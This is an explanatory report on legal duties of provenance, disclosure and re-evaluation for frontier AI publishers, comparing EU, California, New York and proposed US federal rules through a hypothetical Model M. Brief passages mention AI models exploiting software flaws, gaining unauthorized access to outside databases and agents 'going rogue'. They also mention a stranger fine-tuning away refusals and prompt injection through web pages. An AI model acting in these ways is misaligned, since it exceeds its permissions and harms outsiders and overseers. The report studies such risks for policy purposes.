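# Provenance, disclosure formats and re-evaluation schedules as duties on publishers of frontier AI models

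## What a model publisher releases, and what changes afterwards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It can write prose and software, interpret images and work through long tasks on a computer. Current examples are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Laws usually define the category by the computing power used in training. A model's publisher is the company or group that makes it available to others. Publishers generally release test results at launch, but the models, the software around them and the people who use them change afterwards, so the launch results may no longer apply to what is in use.

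A publisher could have three duties after launch. A provenance duty would require it to show where a model, its training data or its outputs came from. A disclosure duty would require it to report the model's capabilities in a set format. A re-evaluation duty would require it to test a released model again, on a schedule or after certain events. Each duty has to apply to something specific in a release, such as the model's weights, a product built on them, or the model name that customers type into their code.

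### From training run to release

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers produce these weights. They first collect and clean text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model for use through fine-tuning, which continues the training on a narrower set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training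 and testing until they are satisfied.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but altering one can cost far less. According to the same report, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model, a technique called distillation. Recent gains in capability have also come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs, rather than from bigger models. Both can continue after launch, so much of what makes a model capable can still change after the publisher tests it.

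Publishers release models in two forms, hosted and open-weight. A hosted model runs on the publisher's or a hosting company's servers, and the publisher can alter it or switch it off. People reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the publisher cannot recall the copies. For that reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats open-weight release as irreversible and emphasizes what the publisher does beforehand. The same paper cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. On one test of practical biological knowledge in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the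 company's best closed model. If the lag holds, a worrying ability that first appears in a hosted model will probably appear in a downloadable one about a year later.

### The model and the system around it

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other applications. Most systems also include a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and some have a router, which selects the model that will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for software developers lists web search, a code interpreter and computer control among the tools that the model can use.

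One set of weights can therefore become two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as configurations of a single model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general sale with filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and released Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant filters lifted. It did the same with version 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

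Filters can greatly change a model's test score. When a filter blocked a question to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that accuracy was 93.18% with the older model filling in and 55.56% with every refusal counted as a failure, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Both figures are correct, but the higher one measures the two models together, and the lower one measures what a customer gets without the substitute. Neither measures what Fable 5's weights could do with the filters off.

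### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable version of a model. An alias is a stable name that the publisher can point to different snapshots over time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives the example of "gpt-4o", an alias, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", a snapshot, where a company that builds on the alias may see its product behave differently even though nobody has changed its code. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved its "chat-latest" alias to new versions in June, August and October 2026. OpenAI tells customers to expect regular changes.

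The form of a model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same form, is a snapshot, because the company changed its naming scheme between the two. Anthropic commits to keeping a snapshot's weights fixed, but warns that the router, the safety filters and the software that picks each word can change, occasionally with visible effects on behaviour.

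### What publishers test, and what they report

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, names the main kinds in its account of the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Benchmarks score a model on a fixed set of tasks. In red teaming, experts try to get the model to give harmful help or behave harmfully. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform with the model than without it.

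The human studies are informative but small. For Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with specialists in using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. The result is striking if it holds up, but six pairs are too few to establish much. A separate chemistry trial was also small, comparing seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet.

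Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Testers learn little about whether a model can do a dangerous task if it refuses, so they often use a variant without the training that produces refusals. Anthropic did this for its biological red teaming and uplift trials. The variant came from an earlier stage of training than the model on sale, and the company expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare them directly. This is a reasonable way to look for the worst case, but it means that some of the most important findings about a released model come from a variant used only in testing.

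A model report is any document in which a publisher describes a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Publishers often call theirs a system card. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages and covers biological and cyber risks, resistance to misuse, signs of deception, the model's own possible welfare and dozens of benchmarks. Its description of the training data is brief. One paragraph lists public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and another describes the web crawler. The report under the European code has a different purpose. According to CSET, the publisher must use it to justify its judgement that the model's large-scale risks are acceptable, and has to publish only a summary, and only in some cases.

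Publishers also revise their reports after release. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Within four weeks, it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, updated some of its alignment evaluations, and added an appendix on "dots", a new always-on agent that runs on the same model. It also cautions that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its test sets and grading methods have changed.

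### Three layers of change

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release by where in the product they occur.

Changes at the model layer, such as further training and quantization, alter the weights. Quantization stores them at lower numerical precision to save memory. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant to improve the length of answers, but the update apparently affected more than style. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that its monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

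The system layer is everything around the weights: system prompts, filters and other safeguards, tools, routing, and the amount of computing a model may spend on an answer. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and mistakenly reduced the extended thinking setting too. The company took more than three weeks to restore the extended setting. In September it fixed a fault in how images reached two newer models and advised customers who relied on images to rerun their evaluations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to the market under the same name in July 2026, after an interruption over US export controls, with a new filter that blocks the bypass technique behind the controls in over 99% of cases.

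At the surface layer, the difference is how a user reaches the model. When a filter stopped a request to Fable 5 at launch, Anthropic's apps passed the request to the older model and told the user. The API refused by default and gave a reason, according to Anthropic. A substitution partway through a session also counts. OpenAI says that since March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who use up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking have been switched to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

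Users often can't tell a change to a model's weights from a change elsewhere in the product. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress and, in the same notice, that its router would now send such conversations to that model. Someone who noticed ChatGPT answering differently that week could not have told which change was responsible. The distinction still matters legally. Abraham and Bucknall find that current rules apply mainly to the weights, while many changes happen elsewhere.

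### What the duties would ask for

Provenance means a checkable record of origin, and the word covers three separate things.

- Provenance of the model has two parts. Chain of custody is an unbroken, checkable link between the model that someone tested and the model that users are getting; Abraham and Bucknall looked for one at nine publishers and found no complete example. Lineage is the record of which earlier models a model derives from, and how.
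- Provenance of training data concerns where the examples came from and on what terms the publisher obtained them.
- Provenance of outputs concerns whether a given text, image or recording came from an AI model, and from which one. A publisher might embed a hidden signal in an image or attach a signed record to the file.

Success in one category does little for the others. A perfect marker on every image, for example, would reveal nothing more about the training data. The categories overlap in distillation, where one model's outputs become another model's training data. The second model gets some of its ability from the first without containing any of its weights, so a lineage record that tracked only weights would miss the connection.

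A disclosure duty would specify the form and contents of a model report, including which snapshot the publisher tested and the tools, amount of elicitation and safeguards used in the test. A re-evaluation duty needs a trigger, which could be a date, a set increase in computing power or an event such as a new tool. If the trigger is a change to the model, the rule must also define a "substantial modification", a change large enough to require a new report or assessment. Either duty could involve an independent verifier, an outside body that checks the publisher's claims or procedures and reports on them.

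### The case of Model M

An invented example shows how these pieces interact. In March a company releases a hosted model, M. Customers can call the snapshot, M-1, or the alias "m-latest", which points to it. The accompanying report makes five statements:

- M-1 solves 40% of a set of computer-hacking tasks, working without internet access.
- A filter on the company's servers blocks 98% of requests for help with biological weapons.
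- The training data came from public web pages and licensed books.
- The company's service puts a hidden marker in every image that M produces.
- On this evidence, the risk of catastrophic misuse is low.

In May the company fine-tunes M-1 to write better software, saves the result as M-2 and points the alias "m-latest" at it. All five statements still hold for customers who call M-1 by name. Customers who use "m-latest" now get a model with no hacking score, and the software training may well have made it better at hacking. The account of the training data omits the fine-tuning data. The 98% figure still applies if the filter reads only incoming requests, but the filter needs a new test if it also reads the model's answers. The image marker works as before. The conclusion about risk may still be right for M-2, but M-1's hacking score no longer supports it.

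In June the company gives both snapshots a web-browsing tool. No weights change, so a rule that covers only weight changes would not apply. Requesting M-1 by name no longer lets a customer avoid the change. The 40% figure is still accurate for the test that produced it, but that test was run without internet access, which the product now has. Browsing also adds a risk that the March report had no reason to examine, which is that the model may follow instructions hidden in a web page.

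In July the company publishes the weights of M-2. The filter and the image marker run on the company's servers and are not part of the file, so neither statement covers a downloaded copy. The low-risk conclusion depended on the filter, and the company can no longer withdraw the model if that conclusion proves wrong. With the weights public, anyone can now confirm that two copies are identical by computing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that already identifies its deployments this way. For M the check would be of little use, because the only report describes M-1.

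In August a stranger fine-tunes M-2 until it stops refusing requests and uploads the result under a new name. The stranger is now a publisher too. Only the March statement about training data still applies, and it covers only part of the new model's history. Users will learn that the copy descends from M only if the stranger mentions it or someone works it out from the weights. A regulator who wanted a fresh report on the copy could ask the company, which has no control over it, or the stranger, who may have no money for testing and no traceable name.

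## What laws and voluntary agreements already require

In December 2026, publishers of frontier models face binding rules in the European Union and California. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, Illinois has also enacted one, and a detailed bill is before the US Congress. Six American companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House. The term for a publisher is "provider" in EU law and "developer" in the American texts, but the duties apply to mostly the same companies.

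Nearly all of these rules require some kind of report when a model goes on sale. They differ much more in what they require afterwards, especially in who decides whether a change is large enough to need a new report.

### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets duties at two levels. The first, in Article 53, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The publisher must document how it trained and tested the model, keep the documentation up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must give a shorter version to companies that build products on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data on the Commission's template, which asks for the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. Publishers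 of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the publisher must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The exemption for open-source publishers does not apply to these models. The publisher must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure.

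The intervals for retesting a model come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from either article. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while other publishers have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

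The code's transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, a fixed list of fields on the model's size, design, licence, training data, computing power and energy use. Two fields concern the model's own provenance. One lists any earlier models the publisher built it from. The other is for evidence of authenticity where it exists, such as a hash of a downloadable file or the web address of a hosted service. A hash is good evidence, but a web address is weak because, like an alias, it can lead to a different snapshot the next day. Signatories complete the form by the time the model reaches the market, update it when the model changes, and keep old versions for ten years, but they don't have to publish it.

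For models with systemic risk, signatories must also write a Safety and Security Model Report, in which they justify their judgement of the risk and state the conditions under which it would no longer hold. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy by the time the model goes on the market. A publisher acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report. The code lists what the report must contain but prescribes no data format, so two publishers can present the same kind of test differently.

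The duty to update this report is the closest thing in current law to a re-evaluation duty. Signatories must update it if they find reasonable grounds to believe that their case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The code's examples of possible causes include further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and better evaluation methods. A publisher making such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers.

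There is also a timetable. For any model that is among its most capable on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The code makes three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and means of acting, such as its tools, have not changed since the last report.
- The publisher will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a model that the publisher has already assessed, for every risk identified.

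The six-month rule probably matters less than it seems to. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, in November, less than six months later. A publisher that releases models this often may seldom owe a scheduled update on its best model, and the rule stops applying to a model once it is no longer among the best, even if millions of people still use it. The duty to update after a material change still applies.

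Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, any further training that a publisher does on its own model, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. The publisher therefore has to keep the existing paperwork accurate but doesn't have to start again with every snapshot. Other guidelines cover people who modify someone else's model.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a publisher to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Because the fines are for breaches of the Act and not of the code, a late six-monthly update would be evidence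 that a publisher had broken Article 55, but the Commission would still have to show that it had.

### California

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

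A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A smaller developer's report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

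A system card that contains this information is enough. The statute does not require the developer to identify the snapshot it tested, describe its elicitation, or use a particular file format. A publisher could therefore comply without telling readers whether a score applies to the model now on sale.

Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a written policy for finding and managing catastrophic risks. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including unreleased ones. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident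 within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, but it sets no timetable for retesting a released model. A developer's duties after release depend mostly on whether the model has been "substantially modified", a term the statute does not define. A large developer's framework must explain how it decides that a change is big enough to need a new report. The developer therefore sets its own threshold, but it must keep to it because breaking its own framework is a violation. Smaller developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they have no framework in which to define the term.

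California defines "substantial modification" in a separate law on training data, AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation on the data they used, and to do so again after a substantial modification. It counts any update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance as a substantial modification, including the results of retraining or fine-tuning. Nothing in SB 53 applies this definition to frontier models, although a court might look to it.

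The penalty under California's SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, and only large developers are subject to it. For the smallest company in that group, one violation would cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

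Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought its text close to California's SB 53. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois legislature then passed a frontier-model bill shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

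SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework its approach to using outside assessors, but it does not require an audit, so the developer can use assessors very little.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would require the largest publishers to undergo outside checks. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and Democrat Lori Trahan is one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

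The federal bill sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer has also, over the past 36 months, taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. California's SB 53 defines large developers by revenue alone, so a start-up that has spent billions on AI but sold little would count as large under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

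All frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model that is new or "includes a substantial modification". The contents resemble California's, with two additions. The report must describe the modification, and "the summaries described in this subsection" must be machine-readable, so that others can check claims about models more easily. None of the other instruments has a format rule like this. The subsection lists kinds of information but no summaries, so it is unclear which parts of the report must be machine-readable. The bill allows but does not require the Commerce Department to prescribe formats, so the department could settle this by regulation.

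A developer could delay publication if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as it sends the report to the Commerce Department on time. A release to vetted partners, such as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5, might qualify.

Large developers would need a framework and a yearly review, as in California. They would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed the framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. It would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the department accepts. California lets the developer choose the alternative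 schedule itself.

A yearly audit of this kind establishes whether a company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were good enough. For very large developers, the bill would leave that second question to independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. This is very hard to certify because there is no agreed way to weigh a benefit like faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic.

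The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on whether they are adequate. Between regular reports, the verifier would have to file a supplement within seven days of concluding that new information, emerging capabilities or material changes to a model have invalidated an earlier favourable finding. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a substantial modification. These rules would not require anyone to rerun a particular capability test every six months, and a verifier could decide that reviewing documents and monitoring data is enough.

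Verifiers would get broad protection from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Their main incentive to be careful would be the risk of losing their licence. The department would have to revoke it if models they verified failed to reach the acceptable level, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification. The term means "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary, and the examples are a new fine-tuning capability for customers, the release of weights, and a new feature. The definition handles changes to the system around a model well, but it is much less clear on changes to the model itself, since retraining the weights is not obviously a change in how the model is deployed. Elsewhere,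 when counting computing power, the bill treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as kinds of substantial modification, which suggests that the drafters used the phrase in two senses. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria.

Breaches of the reporting and verification duties would cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. A 100-day reporting failure could therefore cost $100 million, whereas SB 53 has no daily multiplier. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. By default, such an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. No other provision in these instruments covers models derived through distillation as well as through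 copied weights.

The bill's coverage could narrow over time because the Commerce Department can raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, some dangerous models will fall below 10^26 operations and the department will have no power to cover them.

### Federal pre-emption and the prospects in Congress

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The word "new" makes it unclear whether the bill covers existing laws. A state could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not new. A developer would reply that the bill also bars enforcement, which only makes sense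 for laws that already exist.

The main alternative text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from it, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while the pre-emption in July's FRONTIER Act has no end date. Roll Call also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

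Many other bills are competing for Congress's time. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, Bullis wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that consensus was elusive and President Trump still opposed regulation. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

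### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after that Roll Call report, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report of 3 December, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The gap may be harmless if the auditors spend the first weeks learning how the companies work, but a company can't know whether its auditor is suited to the eventual task until the standards are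 set. The agreement is voluntary, so breaking it carries no statutory penalty.

### Model M under the three sets of rules

Model M, the hypothetical hosted model, went through five events between March and August. Suppose that it took more than 10^26 operations to train and that its publisher has signed the EU code. Suppose also that the FRONTIER Act has become law, that its verifiers are at work, and that the publisher is in the Act's top tier.

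The release in March triggers duties in both the EU and the US. EU law requires the documentation, the public summary of training data and the full safety report. California law and the federal FRONTIER Act both require a public transparency report, and the federal report must be at least partly machine-readable. Separate laws on marking AI-generated content cover the hidden marker in M's images.

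In May the company fine-tunes the model for software work and moves the alias "m-latest" to the new snapshot, M-2. In the EU this is still the same model, but the form needs an update. The safety report needs one too if the training has undermined the low-risk conclusion, and in that case the company has to finish the work before the switch. It has no hacking score for M-2, so it can't be confident that the conclusion still holds unless it runs at least a quick test. If it decides that the change is minor, the six-month rule will probably still require an update in September, because M's abilities have changed. In California, whether the company has to update anything depends on its own framework. M-2's status under the FRONTIER Act is unclear. It might count as a new model, but it fits the definition of a modified one badly, since the company has changed the weights and not the manner of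 deployment. The verifier would have to file a supplement only if it concluded that the fine-tuning had invalidated an earlier finding.

The result is reversed for the web-browsing tool added in June. The FRONTIER Act lists a new feature as an example of a change that can require a report, so a report is due if browsing makes a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary. The company first decides whether it does, through a process its framework must describe, and the Commerce Department's criteria would limit its discretion. The EU code also lists new tools as a possible reason to update. Under SB 53, the company can argue that it has modified only the product around the model, not the model itself. That argument is fairly good unless the company's framework covers tools.

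Publishing the weights in July should be the clearest case for a new assessment, because the company loses both its filter and its power to withdraw the model. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers the release of weights. Under the EU code, losing the filter undermines the case for acceptable risk, so the new assessment has to come before the release. SB 53 is less clear, because the weights are identical to those the company has served since May, and a literal reader could conclude that the company has not deployed a modified version.

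In August a stranger removes M-2's refusals and uploads the modified copy. None of the three regimes clearly requires the company to report on a copy someone else made, although a serious incident involving the copy could require the company to update its EU report. Whether the stranger takes on duties under EU law depends on separate rules for people who modify other publishers' models. An emergency order against M-2 would cover the copy by default, but it would bind the company, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it probably wouldn't bind a stranger working alone.

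### The main instruments compared

| Instrument and status | Who is bound | What triggers a report | Content, format and recipient | Repeat duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55, with the Code of Practice; enforceable since August 2026 | Publishers of general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Placing a model on the market; a change that undermines the case for acceptable risk | Standard form, on request; full safety report to the AI Office; public summary of training data on a template | Safety report at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
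| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Deploying a new or "substantially modified" model | Public report in no set format; internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Yearly framework review; internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
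| New York RAISE Act; takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Deploying a new or substantially modified model; a safety incident | Public framework and report; incidents to the state within 72 hours | Yearly framework review | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act; bill introduced July 2026 | Three tiers above 10^26 operations, by revenue and spending | Deploying a new model or one with a substantial modification | Public report, at least partly machine-readable; audit and verifier reports to the company and government, with redacted public copies | Yearly audit for large developers; verifier report at least every six months for very large ones | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
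| White House accord; signed September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | None known; fixed deadlines instead | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | None |

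## The case for putting these duties into law

Supporters of legal duties broadly agree on why a publisher should not be free to decide what it reveals about a model, but they disagree about how much the law should specify. Some would require disclosure but leave the methods and details to the publisher, while others would have the law set the format and the dates. A third group thinks disclosure achieves little unless a qualified outsider checks it or a government can stop a dangerous model.

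### The shared argument

The argument for legal duties begins with the fact that publishers know more about their models than customers or regulators do. A publisher can test its model with the filters off, read its training records and search its usage logs, while customers and regulators see only the product and what the publisher chooses to write about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the energy industry, where companies understood their effect on the climate better than policymakers did but did not fully share what they knew. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047.

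The comparison with energy companies fits provenance and disclosure duties better than re-evaluation duties. The energy companies already had the information they withheld. A publisher also already knows which snapshot it tested and where it got its training data, so a law can require it to disclose those facts at fairly low cost. But after an update, often nobody knows how dangerous a model is, because nobody has tested it since. A re-evaluation duty requires the publisher to produce new information, and the information gap alone is not enough to show that the extra testing is worth its cost.

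Supporters justify legal duties by pointing to the harm that models can do to outsiders. If a model helps someone release a pathogen or break into a hospital's network, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the publisher. A publisher that weighs the cost of another test only against its own likely losses will test too little. Bommasani and colleagues contrast AI with seat belts, which mainly protect the person who wears one. Nobody can opt out of the effects of a widely used AI system on society. Some harm to outsiders has already happened. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study that Scott Singer led at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

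Competition discourages openness. A candid report can put off customers and reveal to rivals how a model works, while a publisher that says less avoids both risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. A legal duty removes the advantage of saying less among the publishers it covers, but not for those outside its reach.

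Finally, companies can drop practices they adopted voluntarily. In 2025 Amodei pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing safety policies although no federal statute required them to (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). In a letter to OpenAI released in September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that after reports of its agents going rogue, the company appeared to be making changes that would make abuse harder to detect and investigate (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He used the episode to argue for compulsory independent audits. The same day, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

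### Disclosure on the publisher's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic published its two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, an outline for a disclosure law that would cover only large companies. Each company would have to write a policy on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, post it on its website, name a corporate officer responsible for it and certify that it was complying. It would also have to publish a system card when it deployed a new model or added "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. The company could black out trade secrets and dangerous details if it briefly explained each omission.

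The outline leaves the choice of tests to the company. The state would punish false or misleading statements about compliance, and a company would have 30 days to fix a violation before facing penalties. Outsiders could hold the company to its own policy, but a weak policy would be legal as long as the company followed it. The trigger for a new card is also loose. For Model M, the invented example, the web-browsing tool added in June would probably count as a new capability. The fine-tuning in May might not, since it only improved M's existing ability to write software.

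Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They argue that the law should draw on publishers' expertise, because publishers understand their technology best, but that other people must be able to test publishers' claims. The means of verification include protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm after release. Most disclosures should be public, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm, but sensitive material can go to an agency or a certified auditor instead. They don't endorse any particular bill, and they describe transparency as "often insufficient" without further checks. Their proposals therefore go further than Anthropic's outline, which had no role for outside evaluators.

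Singer and his co-authors defend California's SB 53 on similar grounds in their Carnegie study. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets them act now while collecting the evidence for better rules later. On this view, letting companies choose their own methods is useful because regulators can see what several companies tried and require the best of those methods. Singer and his co-authors also say that California needs to go beyond SB 53 with a stronger system of outside evaluation.

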